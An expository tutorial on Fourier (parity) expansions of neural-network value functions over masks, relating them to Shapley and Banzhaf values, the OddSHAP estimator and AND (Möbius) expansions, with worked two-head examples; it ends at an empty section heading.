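# Fourier analysis of interactions among the inputs and components of neural networks

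## Functions on subsets and their Fourier expansion

Researchers often test which words of a prompt or components of a neural network matter for its output by removing them and observing how the output changes. Removing items one at a time gives one number per item, which can be misleading when items interact. Fourier analysis measures these interactions by treating the output as a function of the set of items that remain and splitting that function into a sum of terms, one for each subset of items. The size of a term measures how strongly the items in its subset act jointly. The mathematics comes from theoretical computer science, and O'Donnell's (2021) textbook presents it with applications to voting rules and the testing of unknown functions. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to prompts, images, network components and training data.

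### Two attention heads

The smallest interesting case has two items, such as two attention heads in a language model. Most current language models are transformers, which are networks built in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from some positions in the text to others. Setting a head's output to zero switches it off, so we can test every on/off combination of the two heads in four runs. We use a question that the model answers correctly with both heads on, and record 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the results follow one of two simple rules.

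| Heads left on | AND: the model needs both | OR: either head suffices |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 0 | 1 |
| second only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Removing only the first head from the intact network lowers the output from 1 to 0 under AND but leaves it at 1 under OR. Removing only the second head has the same effects. A researcher who removed heads only one at a time would conclude that the AND network needs both heads and that the OR network uses neither, even though removing both from the OR network lowers its output to 0.

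*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) works through this problem for patching, a technique that overwrites a component's activation with one recorded on a different input. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run ("noising") exposes both inputs of an AND and neither input of an OR. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run ("denoising") does the reverse. The guide gives redundant backup attention heads as an example of an OR that occurs in practice. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that the usual methods for finding the circuit, or subnetwork, behind a behaviour rely mostly on noising and therefore cannot fully recover OR structures. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) starts from the same asymmetry and keeps the circuits found by noising separate from those found by denoising.

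All four runs together remove the ambiguity. The Fourier expansion is a way of organising them that still works with more than two heads.

### Parts, masks and value functions

A part is anything the experiment keeps or removes, such as a word, an image patch, an attention head, a neuron or a training example. For n parts, a mask m is a string of n zeros and ones, where m_i = 1 means that part i is kept and m_i = 0 means that it is removed. S is the set of kept parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for finding interactions in large models, uses the example sentence "The sequel truly elevated the original". Keeping words 1, 2, 5 and 6 corresponds to the mask 110011, and the network receives a neutral mask token in place of the other two words.

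The value function f(S), also written f(m), is the network's output expressed as one number when only the parts in S remain. Researchers choose which number to use. For a classifier of film reviews, Butler and colleagues use the logit of the positive class, which is the raw score before the network converts it into a probability. For generated text, they measure how well the network still predicts the original answer from the masked prompt. For attention heads, they use accuracy on a set of exam questions. For training examples, they use the margin by which a network trained only on S scores the correct class above the others for one test image. Researchers also choose how to remove, or ablate, the other parts, for example by replacing them with a mask token, a zero, or a value from another input. Both choices affect f, so findings about interactions depend on the ablation and the value function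 as well as the network.

### The expansion

For each subset T of the parts there is a parity function χ_T(m) = (−1)^⟨m,T⟩, where ⟨m,T⟩ is the number of parts in T that the mask keeps. It equals +1 if that number is even and −1 if it is odd. For the empty subset it is always 1. Every value function is a weighted sum of these:

f(m) = Σ_T F(T) (−1)^⟨m,T⟩

The weights F(T) are the Fourier coefficients, and the full list of them is the spectrum. The same signs recover each weight from the recorded outputs:

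F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ_m f(m) (−1)^⟨m,T⟩

In words, F(T) is the average of f times χ_T over all 2ⁿ masks. F(∅) is simply the average output.

The second formula works because the parity functions are orthonormal when every mask has equal probability: the average of χ_S χ_T is 1 if S = T and 0 otherwise. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell and Tan, 2012) gives a short proof. The signs of parts in both S and T cancel, so χ_S χ_T is the parity function of the parts in exactly one of the two sets. If S and T differ, there is at least one such part, so half of all masks keep an even number of these parts and the product averages to zero. There are 2ⁿ parity functions, and a function on masks has 2ⁿ values, so the parity functions form a basis and the expansion is unique.

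The proof requires all masks to be equally likely. If masks kept each part with probability 0.9, a single-part parity function would average −0.8 instead of 0, and the parity functions would no longer be orthogonal.

Textbooks usually write the same thing with signs in place of zeros and ones. Set x_i = 1 − 2m_i, which is −1 for a part that stays and +1 for a part that goes. Then χ_T is the product of the x_i in T, and f becomes an ordinary polynomial in which no variable appears squared. This makes the two-head example quick to do by hand. The factor (1 − x_i)/2 equals 1 when head i stays and 0 when it goes, so AND is the product of two such factors:

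AND: f = (1 − x₁)/2 · (1 − x₂)/2 = 1/4 − χ₁/4 − χ₂/4 + χ₁₂/4

OR fails only when both heads are gone, so it is 1 minus the product of the opposite factors:

OR: f = 1 − (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 = 3/4 − χ₁/4 − χ₂/4 − χ₁₂/4

With both heads on, χ₁ = χ₂ = −1 and χ₁₂ = +1. The first sum is then 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and the second is 3/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 = 1, as expected.

The single-head coefficients are the same for AND and OR. F({1}) is −1/2 times the average change in output from adding head 1, taken over both states of head 2. This average is the head's Banzhaf value, a relative of the better-known Shapley value. Under AND, adding head 1 changes the output by 1 if head 2 is present and by 0 if it is absent. Under OR, the change is 0 if head 2 is present and 1 if it is absent, so the average is 1/2 in both cases. The minus sign comes from the convention that a kept part has parity −1,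 which gives a part that raises the output on average a negative coefficient.

Apart from the constant, the two expansions differ only in the pair coefficient, which for two parts is

F({1,2}) = ¼ [f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)]

The bracket is the joint gain from adding both heads minus the sum of the separate gains. It is +1 for AND, where the heads are synergistic, and −1 for OR, where they are redundant. If each head contributed half a point regardless of the other, which *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* would call an ADDER gate, the bracket would be 0 and the single-head coefficients would again be −1/4. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of ProxySPEX, interprets signs this way for a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball. The patches showing the dog and the ball interact positively, while patches showing different areas of the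 dog interact negatively because their information overlaps.

"Synergy" and "redundancy" here describe gains from adding parts. The comparison reverses if we measure damage from removing them. Under AND, removing either input alone lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, which is less than the sum of the two single removals, so AND looks redundant. The bracket is the same in either direction, so the sign of the coefficient is a safer guide than a verbal description of an ablation.

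With more than two parts, F({i,j}) is a quarter of the same bracket averaged over every setting of the other parts. Opposite interactions can cancel in this average. If two heads are synergistic in half of the settings and equally redundant in the rest, their pair coefficient is zero, and their interaction appears only in terms with three or more parts.

Signs also depend on conventions, which vary even within papers. Kang and colleagues first use S for the words they replace, then for the unmasked positions (m_i = 1). Exchanging "kept" and "removed" multiplies F(T) by −1 when T has an odd number of parts, such as one or three, and leaves the other coefficients, including those for pairs, unchanged. *Influence as soft sparsity* (2026), a statistical paper on functions of zeros and ones, builds its parity functions from 2x_i − 1, which has the same effect. Scale also varies. Gorji, Amrollahi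 and Krause, in *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias*, divide by √2ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ, which would double every coefficient in the two-head example.

### Quantities computed from the spectrum

Squaring the expansion and averaging over all masks makes the cross terms vanish, by orthonormality. What remains is Parseval's identity:

(1/2ⁿ) Σ_m f(m)² = Σ_T F(T)²

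For AND, the left side is 1/4, since one mask in four gives 1, and the right side is four times 1/16. For OR, both sides are 3/4. Leaving out the constant term gives the variance of f over random masks, which is the sum of F(T)² over all nonempty T. This variance is 3/16 for both functions, and each of the three nonconstant terms contributes a third of it. The identity matters in practice, according to Kang and colleagues, because small noise in the recorded outputs stays small in the Fourier coefficients, whereas it can grow when one describes f by AND terms instead.

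The degree of a term is the number of parts in its subset, and the degree of f is the highest degree among its terms with nonzero coefficients. AND and OR on two heads have degree 2, and the additive rule has degree 1. A function is sparse if a few terms reproduce it almost completely. Neither sparsity nor low degree implies the other. A parity function on ten parts has only one term but has degree 10, and a function of 100 parts with degree 2 may have 4,950 pair terms.

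The influence of a part is the mean squared half-change in f when one flips that part between kept and removed. Under AND, flipping head 1 changes the output by 1 in half of the cases, so its influence is ½ · (½)² = 1/8. O'Donnell proves that a part's influence also equals the sum of F(T)² over all T that contain the part, which here is 1/16 + 1/16. The average sensitivity is the sum of the influences of all parts. It equals Σ_T |T| F(T)², because the sum counts each F(T)² once for every part in T, and for AND it is 1/4. The name comes from functions with outputs ±1, for which average sensitivity is the average number of parts whose flipping reverses the output. With outputs 0 and 1, it is a quarter of that number. Average sensitivity is at least the variance, and the two are equal only if all nonconstant terms have degree 1.

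Noise stability measures how f behaves when many entries of a mask can change at once. It compares f on a random mask with f on a noisy copy, in which each entry keeps its value with probability ρ and is otherwise redrawn at random. The noise stability of f at ρ is the average product of the two outputs, which equals Σ_T ρ^|T| F(T)². Terms for sets T with many parts shrink fastest as ρ decreases, because changing any single entry in T flips the sign of its parity. For AND, the formula gives (1 + ρ)²/16, or 9/64 at ρ = 1/2. For any f, the slope at ρ = 1 equals the average sensitivity, which is 1/4 for AND.

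Faithfulness measures how well a simpler function g approximates f. It is the R² of statistics, which is 1 minus the ratio of g's mean squared error over all masks to the variance of f. If g keeps the constant and single-head terms of AND but drops the pair term, the error is 1/16 and the variance is 3/16, so the faithfulness is 2/3, the highest any additive formula can achieve. R² is negative when g does worse than always predicting the average output of f.

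| | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| F(∅) | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| F({1}) and F({2}) | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| F({1,2}) | 1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| Variance | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/8 |
| Influence of each head | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Average sensitivity | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Noise stability at ρ = 1/2 | 9/64 | 41/64 | 20/64 |
| R² without the pair term | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

AND and OR have the same variance, influence, average sensitivity and R², because these depend on squared coefficients and squaring discards the sign. Their noise stabilities differ only because their constant terms differ. These quantities can therefore show how much parts interact, but not whether the interaction is synergy or redundancy.

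R² is also limited because it averages over masks, and with 100 parts, more than 99 percent of all masks keep between 35 and 65 of them. The intact network is one mask out of 2¹⁰⁰, so it has practically no weight in R². An approximation can therefore score close to 1 and still be wrong about the network with nothing removed, or with only one or two parts removed, which may be the cases researchers care about most.

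### Input bits and masks

The same formulas appear in a second literature, where the binary variables are the input itself. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies transformers that read a string of n symbols, each either +1 or −1. Flipping a symbol produces another valid input instead of removing part of one. Average sensitivity, defined as above, varies widely between simple tasks. PARITY, which asks whether the number of ones is even, has average sensitivity n, because every flip changes the answer. The average sensitivity of MAJORITY grows like √n. FIRST, which returns the first symbol, has average sensitivity 1, and MEAN, which returns the average of the symbols, has 1/n.

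A network has one function of input bits, which describes what it computes across all inputs of a given length, but it has a different function of masks for each prompt. Masking also gives the network inputs that may never have appeared in training, such as a sentence with half of its words blanked out, so the output depends partly on how the network handles unfamiliar inputs.

Results do not automatically carry over between spectra over input bits and spectra over masks. A transformer that computes PARITY perfectly on ten bits has a spectrum over input bits with a single term, of degree 10. When some of the bits are masked, the task no longer defines a right answer, so the spectrum over masks could be almost anything. A proof that transformers favour low-degree functions of their input bits may make low-degree mask spectra more plausible, but it does not establish them.

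### The cost of a full spectrum

The 2ⁿ outputs determine the 2ⁿ coefficients and vice versa. Gorji and colleagues write the conversion as one multiplication by a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s with 2ⁿ rows. Their small network has ten input bits, so this requires 1,024 evaluations, which is easy. An input with 100 parts would require about 10³⁰. The film reviews that Butler and colleagues analyse are longer still, with between 256 and 512 words.

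Because F(T) is an average, a modest random sample of masks is enough to estimate it, however large n is. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, 10,000 masks give a standard error of at most 0.01. Choosing which T to examine is harder. A set of 100 parts has about 79 million subsets with five members or fewer, and with a standard error of 0.01, thousands of them would seem to have sizeable coefficients by chance alone.

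Every practical method therefore assumes something about the spectrum. One can assume low degree and fit all terms of up to d parts, but the number of these terms grows like n^d for n parts. SPEX also assumes sparsity, and chooses its masks so that a few large coefficients can be found without searching through all the candidates. According to Butler and colleagues, it needs roughly 20,000 runs for interactions of up to five among 100 parts. ProxySPEX adds the assumption of hierarchy, meaning that a large term on several parts comes with large terms on its subsets, and uses about a tenth as many runs.

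The SPEX paper says that the method can fail if the spectrum is not sparse, and the ProxySPEX paper reports that its method did worse in simulations on functions that were sparse but not hierarchical. As a partial check, both papers report R² on new random masks that were not used for fitting. A high R² means that the terms found account for most of the variance, but they could still miss a large number of small terms, or a rare combination of parts that has a large effect on the few masks that contain it.

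## How Fourier coefficients relate to Shapley and Banzhaf values

Most explanations of a model's output give each part one score rather than computing a full spectrum. The best-known score is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In machine learning, the parts are the players and the value function f gives the winnings. The Banzhaf value also comes from cooperative game theory. Both values are weighted sums of Fourier coefficients, and the weights determine which interactions each value includes.

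### Two averages of the same gains

Both values average the gain f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) from adding part i to a set S of other parts. The Banzhaf value gives every set S the same weight. The Shapley value gives every size of S the same total weight, which is equivalent to averaging the gain from adding part i over all orders in which the parts can be added.

As in the two-head example, F({i}) is −1/2 times the equally weighted average gain, because masks that keep part i have sign −1 and all others have sign +1. Therefore

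Banzhaf(i) = −2 F({i})

For the Shapley value, it is easiest to start with a single parity function χ_T. Adding a part outside T never changes χ_T, so that part gets 0. The parts inside T have identical roles and get equal shares. In any order, the gains add up to the output with all parts minus the output with none, which for χ_T is (−1)^|T| − 1. This is 0 if T has an even number of parts and −2 if it has an odd number. Each part of an odd-sized T therefore gets −2/|T|. Gains are linear in f, so the contributions of all the terms add up:

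Shapley(i) = −2 Σ F(S)/|S|, summed over all odd-sized S that contain i

Kang and colleagues give a longer derivation of the same formula using AND terms, each of which equals 1 only if the mask keeps every part in a given subset.

With two parts, the only odd-sized sets are the single parts, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values agree. Each head gets 1/2 under both AND and OR. With three or more parts, the two values can differ. Suppose f is the XOR of three mask bits, which is 1 if the mask keeps an odd number of parts and 0 otherwise. Then f = 1/2 − χ₁₂₃/2, and the only nonconstant coefficient is F({1,2,3}) = −1/2. Each part has a Shapley value of −2 · (−1/2)/3 = 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 0.

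The gains confirm this. Adding part 1 raises the output by 1 if the other two parts are both absent or both present, and lowers it by 1 if exactly one is present. The Banzhaf value weights these four cases equally, so the gains cancel and its value is 0. The Shapley value weights the cases with neither or both by 1/3 each and the two cases with exactly one by 1/6 each, which gives 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/3.

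Neither value describes XOR well. A Banzhaf value of 0 suggests that the parts do nothing, although flipping any one always changes the output. Each part would also get a Shapley value of 1/3 if it simply added 1/3 to the output. For the XOR of four bits, the Shapley values are 0 too, because the only nonconstant Fourier term has an even number of parts.

### Scores for groups of parts

Several scores extend these values to a subset T. One of them, the Banzhaf interaction index, is the joint difference for T averaged over all settings of the other parts. For two parts, the joint difference is the bracket in the formula for F({1,2}). For larger T, it is the sum of the outputs for all 2^|T| ways of keeping or removing the parts of T, with a plus sign if the number of removed parts is even and a minus sign if it is odd. These signs equal χ_T multiplied by (−1)^|T|, so the index equals (−2)^|T|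 F(T).

For AND, this gives 4 · 1/4 = 1, which matches the bracket. The conversion table in Butler and colleagues' appendix has −2F(T) instead. That formula is right for single parts, but for the AND pair it gives −1/2, which would make two synergistic heads look redundant. It is probably a misprint, since they refer to the derivation by Kang and colleagues, which has the factor (−2)^|T|.

The Shapley interaction index averages the same joint difference with weights that depend on how many other parts are present. Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shapley scores are the coefficients of the best approximation to f by AND terms of at most ℓ parts. Faith-Banzhaf weights all masks equally, while Faith-Shapley uses the Shapley weights and requires the approximation to equal f when all parts or no parts remain. In the table, t and s are the numbers of parts in T and S, and the AND term of T has weight A(T)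 = (−2)^t Σ F(S), where the sum is over all S that contain T.

| Score of T | In Fourier coefficients | One head of AND | Both heads of AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf interaction | (−2)^t F(T) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley interaction | (−2)^t Σ F(S)/(s − t + 1), over S ⊇ T with s − t even | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, ℓ = 2 | (−2)^t Σ F(S), over S ⊇ T with s ≤ ℓ | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shapley, ℓ = 2 | A(T) plus the correction below | 0 | 1 |

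The correction for Faith-Shapley redistributes the AND terms that are too large for the approximation:

(−1)^(ℓ−t) · t/(ℓ+t) · C(ℓ,t) · Σ A(S) · C(s−1,ℓ)/C(s+ℓ−1,ℓ+t), over S ⊃ T with s > ℓ

Here C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With ℓ = 2, the two-head example has no larger terms, so the correction is zero. With ℓ = 1, A({1}) is 0 and the correction is 1/2 · 1 · 1 = 1/2, so their sum is 1/2, the Shapley value. Faith-Banzhaf with ℓ = 1 also gives 1/2, the Banzhaf value.

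With ℓ = 2, both faithful scores are 0 for each single head because the approximation can reproduce AND exactly with one pair term. The score for one part therefore depends on which larger terms the approximation may include. Fourier coefficients do not depend on this choice, so F({1}) is −1/4 however many other terms are included.

### The error from dropping large terms

Suppose that an explanation g may use only terms with at most d parts, and that we judge it by its mean squared error over uniformly random masks. If G(T) are the Fourier coefficients of g, then f − g has coefficients F(T) − G(T), and Parseval's identity gives

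mean squared error = Σ_{|T| ≤ d} (F(T) − G(T))² + Σ_{|T| > d} F(T)²

The choice of g does not affect the second sum. The first sum is zero when G(T) = F(T) for every allowed term. The best approximation of degree d therefore keeps the terms of f up to degree d unchanged, and its squared error equals the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms it drops. The same argument works for any fixed list of allowed terms.

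The R² of the best approximation is then the share of the variance that comes from Fourier terms of degree 1 to d. Kang and colleagues fitted Faith-Banzhaf approximations of increasing degree to inputs with 8 to 15 parts. On film reviews, with words as parts, the average R² was 0.84 for single words and 0.96 with pairs. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as parts, it was 0.38 for single sentences, 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with triples and 0.84 with groups of four. These are estimates from regressions, but they suggest that most of the variance on HotpotQA came from interactions, which scores for single sentences cannot reproduce.

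Shapley values do not give the best additive approximation under this measure. The best additive approximation to AND is −1/4 + m₁/2 + m₂/2, which is off by 1/4 on all four masks and has an R² of 2/3. The Shapley approximation, m₁/2 + m₂/2, is exact with both heads or neither but off by 1/2 with only one, so its R² is 1/3. For the three-part XOR, the best additive approximation is the constant 1/2, with an R² of 0, while the Shapley approximation has an R² of −1/3.

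The gap can be very large on long inputs. Kang and colleagues measured an average R² of 0.62 for Shapley values and 0.84 for Banzhaf values on reviews of 8 to 15 words. On reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, the averages were −17.31 and 0.59. They note that Shapley values are meant to add up to the output on the unmasked input, not to predict the output on random masks. A random mask on a long review keeps about half of the words, so the Shapley approximation predicts something near the midpoint between the intact output and the fully masked output. If the network's average output on such masks differs from that midpoint, the approximation is wrong by about the same amount on nearly every mask. Errors in estimating so many Shapley values may also lower the R².

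### Efficiency and consistency

*Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this conflict with a medical example. An AI system recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive test signals, A, B and C, and explains the dose with weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what the dose would be without C. The original weights imply 2 units, but the system recommends 3 and now gives A and B a weight of 1.5 each.

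They call an explanation efficient on an input if it gives exactly the network's output there, and a method consistent if it gives the same explanation for every input, where the inputs are the masked versions of one original. They prove that no method can always be interpretable, efficient and consistent at once. If a method uses one function g for every mask, and g always matches the output of the network f, then g is f, so the explanation is only as interpretable as the network itself.

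Shapley values add up to the difference between the output on the intact input and the output with everything removed, but if one part is removed and they are recomputed, the values of the remaining parts can change. Keeping only the low-degree Fourier terms gives a single explanation for all masks, though it may not be exact for any of them. For example, the additive approximation to AND is wrong even when nothing is removed.

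The paper also has a quantitative version, which allows different explanations g₁, g₂ and so on for different groups of masks. Their total error plus their total distance from their average is at least the error of the best single explanation, measured here as root mean squared error. For additive explanations of AND, this lower bound is √(1/16) = 1/4. One could explain AND exactly with "head 1 adds 1" when head 2 is on and "head 1 adds 0" when it is off. The error is then zero, but the total distance of the two explanations from their average is 1/2.

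To test consistent explanations, Zhang and colleagues used Harmonica, an algorithm that runs the network on random masks and fits parity terms up to a chosen degree, with a penalty that favours sparse solutions. They masked whole sentences in film reviews and 16 image regions in ImageNet photographs. They then summed the squared differences between the true and fitted Fourier coefficients over all terms of degree 3 or less. On the reviews, this error was 0.174 for Harmonica with terms up to degree 3, 1.390 for SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, and 15.528 for Faith-Shapley. On ImageNet the errors were 0.246, 2.023 and 0.430, in the same order. This measure favours Harmonica, which fits exactly these coefficients. Harmonica had the lowest prediction error on ImageNet only on neighbourhoods in which more than one region could be masked.

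An additive explanation can therefore be exact for every ablation only if f is additive. The low-degree Fourier terms are better for predicting the effects of many different ablations, while Shapley values suit the narrower task of dividing the intact network's output.

### Odd terms and paired sampling

The Shapley formula contains only odd-sized terms. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, use this to explain a popular sampling trick. Let Sᶜ be the complement of S, which keeps exactly the parts that S removes. Every value function is the sum of an odd and an even component:

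f_odd(S) = (f(S) − f(Sᶜ))/2

f_even(S) = (f(S) + f(Sᶜ))/2

Exchanging kept and removed parts multiplies χ_T by (−1)^|T|, so f_odd consists of the odd-sized terms and f_even of the even-sized terms, and f has the same Shapley values as f_odd. This can also be proved without Fourier coefficients. The Shapley value of part i is a weighted sum of outputs in which the weights of S and Sᶜ are equal in size and opposite in sign, so it is zero whenever f(S) = f(Sᶜ) for all S, as is true of f_even.

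AND, OR and the additive rule on two heads all have the same odd component, which is 1/2 with both heads on, −1/2 with neither on and 0 with one on. They differ only in their even components, so their Shapley values are identical. Pair interactions never affect Shapley values, but interactions of three or five parts can.

Computing exact Shapley values for n parts requires the outputs for all 2ⁿ masks, so researchers usually estimate them. KernelSHAP, a widely used estimator, relies on the fact that Shapley values are the coefficients of the additive approximation that is exact when all parts or no parts are kept and minimises the weighted squared error on the other masks. A mask that keeps ℓ parts has weight 1/(ℓ(n − ℓ)C(n,ℓ)). KernelSHAP fits this approximation to a sample of masks, so a pair interaction can look like an effect of single parts, even though it doesn't change the true Shapley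 values.

Paired sampling reduces this problem by including the complement of every sampled mask. For an approximation g, the two squared errors in a pair add up to

2(f_odd(S) − g_odd(S))² + 2(f_even(S) − g_even(S))²

The cross terms cancel, so the regression splits into separate problems for the odd and even components, and errors in fitting the even component no longer affect the estimates. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) had already proved the special case that KernelSHAP with paired samples gives exactly the same estimates as a regression that also includes every pair of parts. They conjectured that a fit of any odd degree k gives the same estimates as one of degree k + 1, and the later paper proves this.

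With pairing, m masks provide only m/2 independent observations, so the later paper does not claim that pairing always helps. But in its experiments with 5,000 to 20,000 masks, unpaired sampling always did worse than paired sampling.

### OddSHAP

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues also present OddSHAP, an estimator that fits only odd terms. It works as follows:

1. Draw m masks in complementary pairs, with every mask size equally likely, and run the network on them.
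2. Train an ensemble of decision trees to predict the output from the mask. ProxySPEX reads the trees' Fourier coefficients and selects the largest odd-sized terms, about m/10 − n of them.
3. Take half the difference between the two outputs in each pair, which gives f_odd directly.
4. Fit the n single-part terms and the selected larger terms to these values, using the KernelSHAP weights and requiring the fit to be exact with all parts or none.
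5. Convert the fitted coefficients into Shapley values with the formula −2 Σ F(S)/|S|.

With 14 parts and 1,440 masks, for example, the regression has 14 single-part terms and 130 larger ones. If there are fewer than ten masks per part, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees.

The benchmark covered eight value functions, each with 14 to 101 parts and 30 predictions. Two came from neural networks: DistilBERT, a language model that classified film review excerpts, and a vision transformer (ViT) that classified images. The other six came from tree models trained on tabular data. The true Shapley values could be computed for comparison in all eight cases. The table gives results for about 100 evaluations per part, with ranks averaged over all eight value functions and mean squared errors for the two neural networks.

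| Method | Average rank | Error, DistilBERT | Error, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.50 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| RegressionMSR (trees with a correction) | 2.62 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LeverageSHAP (additive regression) | 3.25 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Trees without a correction | 5.00 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| FourierSHAP (sparse spectrum) | 9.12 | 1.9 × 10⁻² | 4.9 × 10⁻³ |

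OddSHAP had the best average rank of the eleven methods, but RegressionMSR had a lower mean error on both neural networks. OddSHAP's lead comes from the tree models, so the benchmark does not show that it is the better choice for neural networks.

Including larger interactions reduced the error. With 10,000 masks and about 1,000 regression terms, OddSHAP's error was at most one sixth of LeverageSHAP's on every value function. Adding too many terms caused overfitting and raised the error again.

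The benchmark also included a method that assumes no interactions of five or more parts. It did better than OddSHAP on one of the tree models, with an error of 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ against 4.2 × 10⁻⁶, but on DistilBERT its error was about 35 times OddSHAP's. The spectra estimated with SPEX had almost no weight above degree 5 for the tree models but a significant amount for both neural networks. Two networks are a small sample, but a low-degree approximation that works for tree models may miss more in a neural network.

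### Misspecification bias

FourierSHAP, a method by Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, ranked last. It approximates f with a sparse Fourier spectrum and returns the exact Shapley values of the approximation. These can be correct for f if its spectrum is sparse. Otherwise they may differ from f's Shapley values, and running the network on more masks may not remove the difference. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues call this misspecification bias.

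An approximation can lose little R² and still give heavily biased Shapley values. Suppose that f is the sum of two terms, one that is 1 if the mask keeps part 1 and one that is 1 if it keeps all 20 parts. The second term is an AND whose Fourier coefficients all have size 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A sparse approximation would drop nearly all of them and still have an R² above 0.9999. Yet the AND adds 1/20 to the Shapley value of every part, so dropping it halves the sum of the Shapley values from 2 to 1.

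*SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves a bound on the change in Shapley values in terms of the discarded weight. But it expands the predictor in a basis of functions of its inputs, so the result does not directly apply to spectra over masks. The 20-part example shows that any such bound for masks must allow large changes when there are many parts.

OddSHAP also leaves out most terms, but its regression avoids this bias. The best additive fit to f under the KernelSHAP weights and constraints gives the true Shapley values. Fitting a larger family of functions first, then finding the best additive fit to the result, gives the same additive function if the larger family includes all the additive ones. The intermediate fit therefore has the same Shapley values as f even if it lacks many of f's interactions. Using a limited number of masks still causes sampling error,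 but this error vanishes as the sample approaches all 2ⁿ masks. RegressionMSR removes the bias by estimating how much the trees' errors contribute to the Shapley values and adding this to the trees' own Shapley values.

The two tree methods in the table use the same kind of trees, and this correction reduced the error on DistilBERT from 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. The benchmark has no corrected version of FourierSHAP, so it does not show how much of that method's error is bias and how much comes from recovering a spectrum from so few evaluations.

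## Parity terms and AND terms as two descriptions of one function

AND terms, used so far only to derive interaction scores, also describe a value function completely. Each one adds its weight to the output only if the mask keeps every part in its subset. This makes AND terms easy to interpret, so many researchers prefer them to parity terms. The choice affects how many terms are needed, since a function with one AND term can have thousands of nonzero Fourier coefficients, and the reverse is also possible.

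### The AND expansion

The AND term of a subset T has the weight A(T), and the output for a set S of kept parts is the sum of the weights of all subsets of S:

f(S) = Σ A(T), over all T ⊆ S

A(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) f(S), over all S ⊆ T

For a pair, the second formula gives the same bracket as in F({1,2}), but with all other parts removed instead of averaged over all their settings. A(T) is also called the Möbius coefficient or Harsanyi dividend.

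*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the expansion with a language model that scores the sentiment of the review "Her acting never fails to impress". The words "never" and "fails" each have a strongly negative term, but their pair term is strongly positive, as one would expect of a double negative. All the terms add up to 0.98. Masking "never" deletes every term that contains it, and the remaining terms add up to −0.96.

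The formula from the previous section, A(T) = (−2)^|T| Σ F(S) over all S ⊇ T, comes from writing each parity function χ_S(m) as the product of (1 − 2m_i) over the parts i in S. Multiplying this out gives a sum over all T ⊆ S, in which each term is (−2)^|T| times the AND of T.

In the other direction, each m_i equals (1 − x_i)/2, where x_i is the sign used earlier for the mask, so

F(S) = (−1)^|S| Σ A(T)/2^|T|, over all T ⊇ S

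For OR on two heads, the three nonconstant Fourier coefficients are each −1/4. The conversion gives A({1}) = A({2}) = −2(−1/4 − 1/4) = 1 and A({1,2}) = 4 · (−1/4) = −1. OR is therefore m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂, where the last term reduces the sum from 2 to 1 when m₁ and m₂ are both 1.

The two kinds of weight depend on different masks. In a prompt of 100 words, the AND term of a pair of words comes from four runs in which at least 98 words are missing. It describes the pair's effect when the other 98 words are missing, which may be a poor guide to its effect in the full prompt. The Fourier coefficient of the same pair comes mostly from runs with about half the words missing.

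### Sparsity depends on the basis

The table compares three functions of k parts, all with outputs 0 and 1.

| Function | Nonzero AND terms | Nonzero Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1, of size 1 | 2^k, each of size 2^−k |
| OR | 2^k − 1, each of size 1 | 2^k, all of size 2^−k except the constant |
| XOR | 2^k − 1, of size 2^(\|T\|−1) | the constant and one other, each of size 1/2 |

For the XOR of three parts, the AND terms are 1 for each part, −2 for each pair and 4 for all three. When all three parts are kept, the terms add up to 3 − 6 + 4 = 1. With ten parts, the largest term is −512, although the output is always 0 or 1. Large positive and negative terms cancel almost exactly, so dropping one can make the approximation very poor. Without the −512 term, the expansion is wrong on only one of the 1,024 masks, but the error there is 512 and R² falls from 1 to −1,023.

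Conversely, the Fourier expansion of a ten-part AND has 1,023 nonconstant coefficients of equal size, so each contributes an equal share of the variance. An approximation needs 921 of them to reach an R² of 0.9.

The degree of a function, unlike its sparsity, is the same in both expansions, because converting a term on a set S from either basis to the other produces terms only on subsets of S. It follows that a function of degree d with s terms in one basis has at most s · 2^d terms in the other, so the choice of basis matters most when a function has terms of high degree. For a function of degree 3, the numbers of terms differ by a factor of at most 8.

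### From input bits to masks
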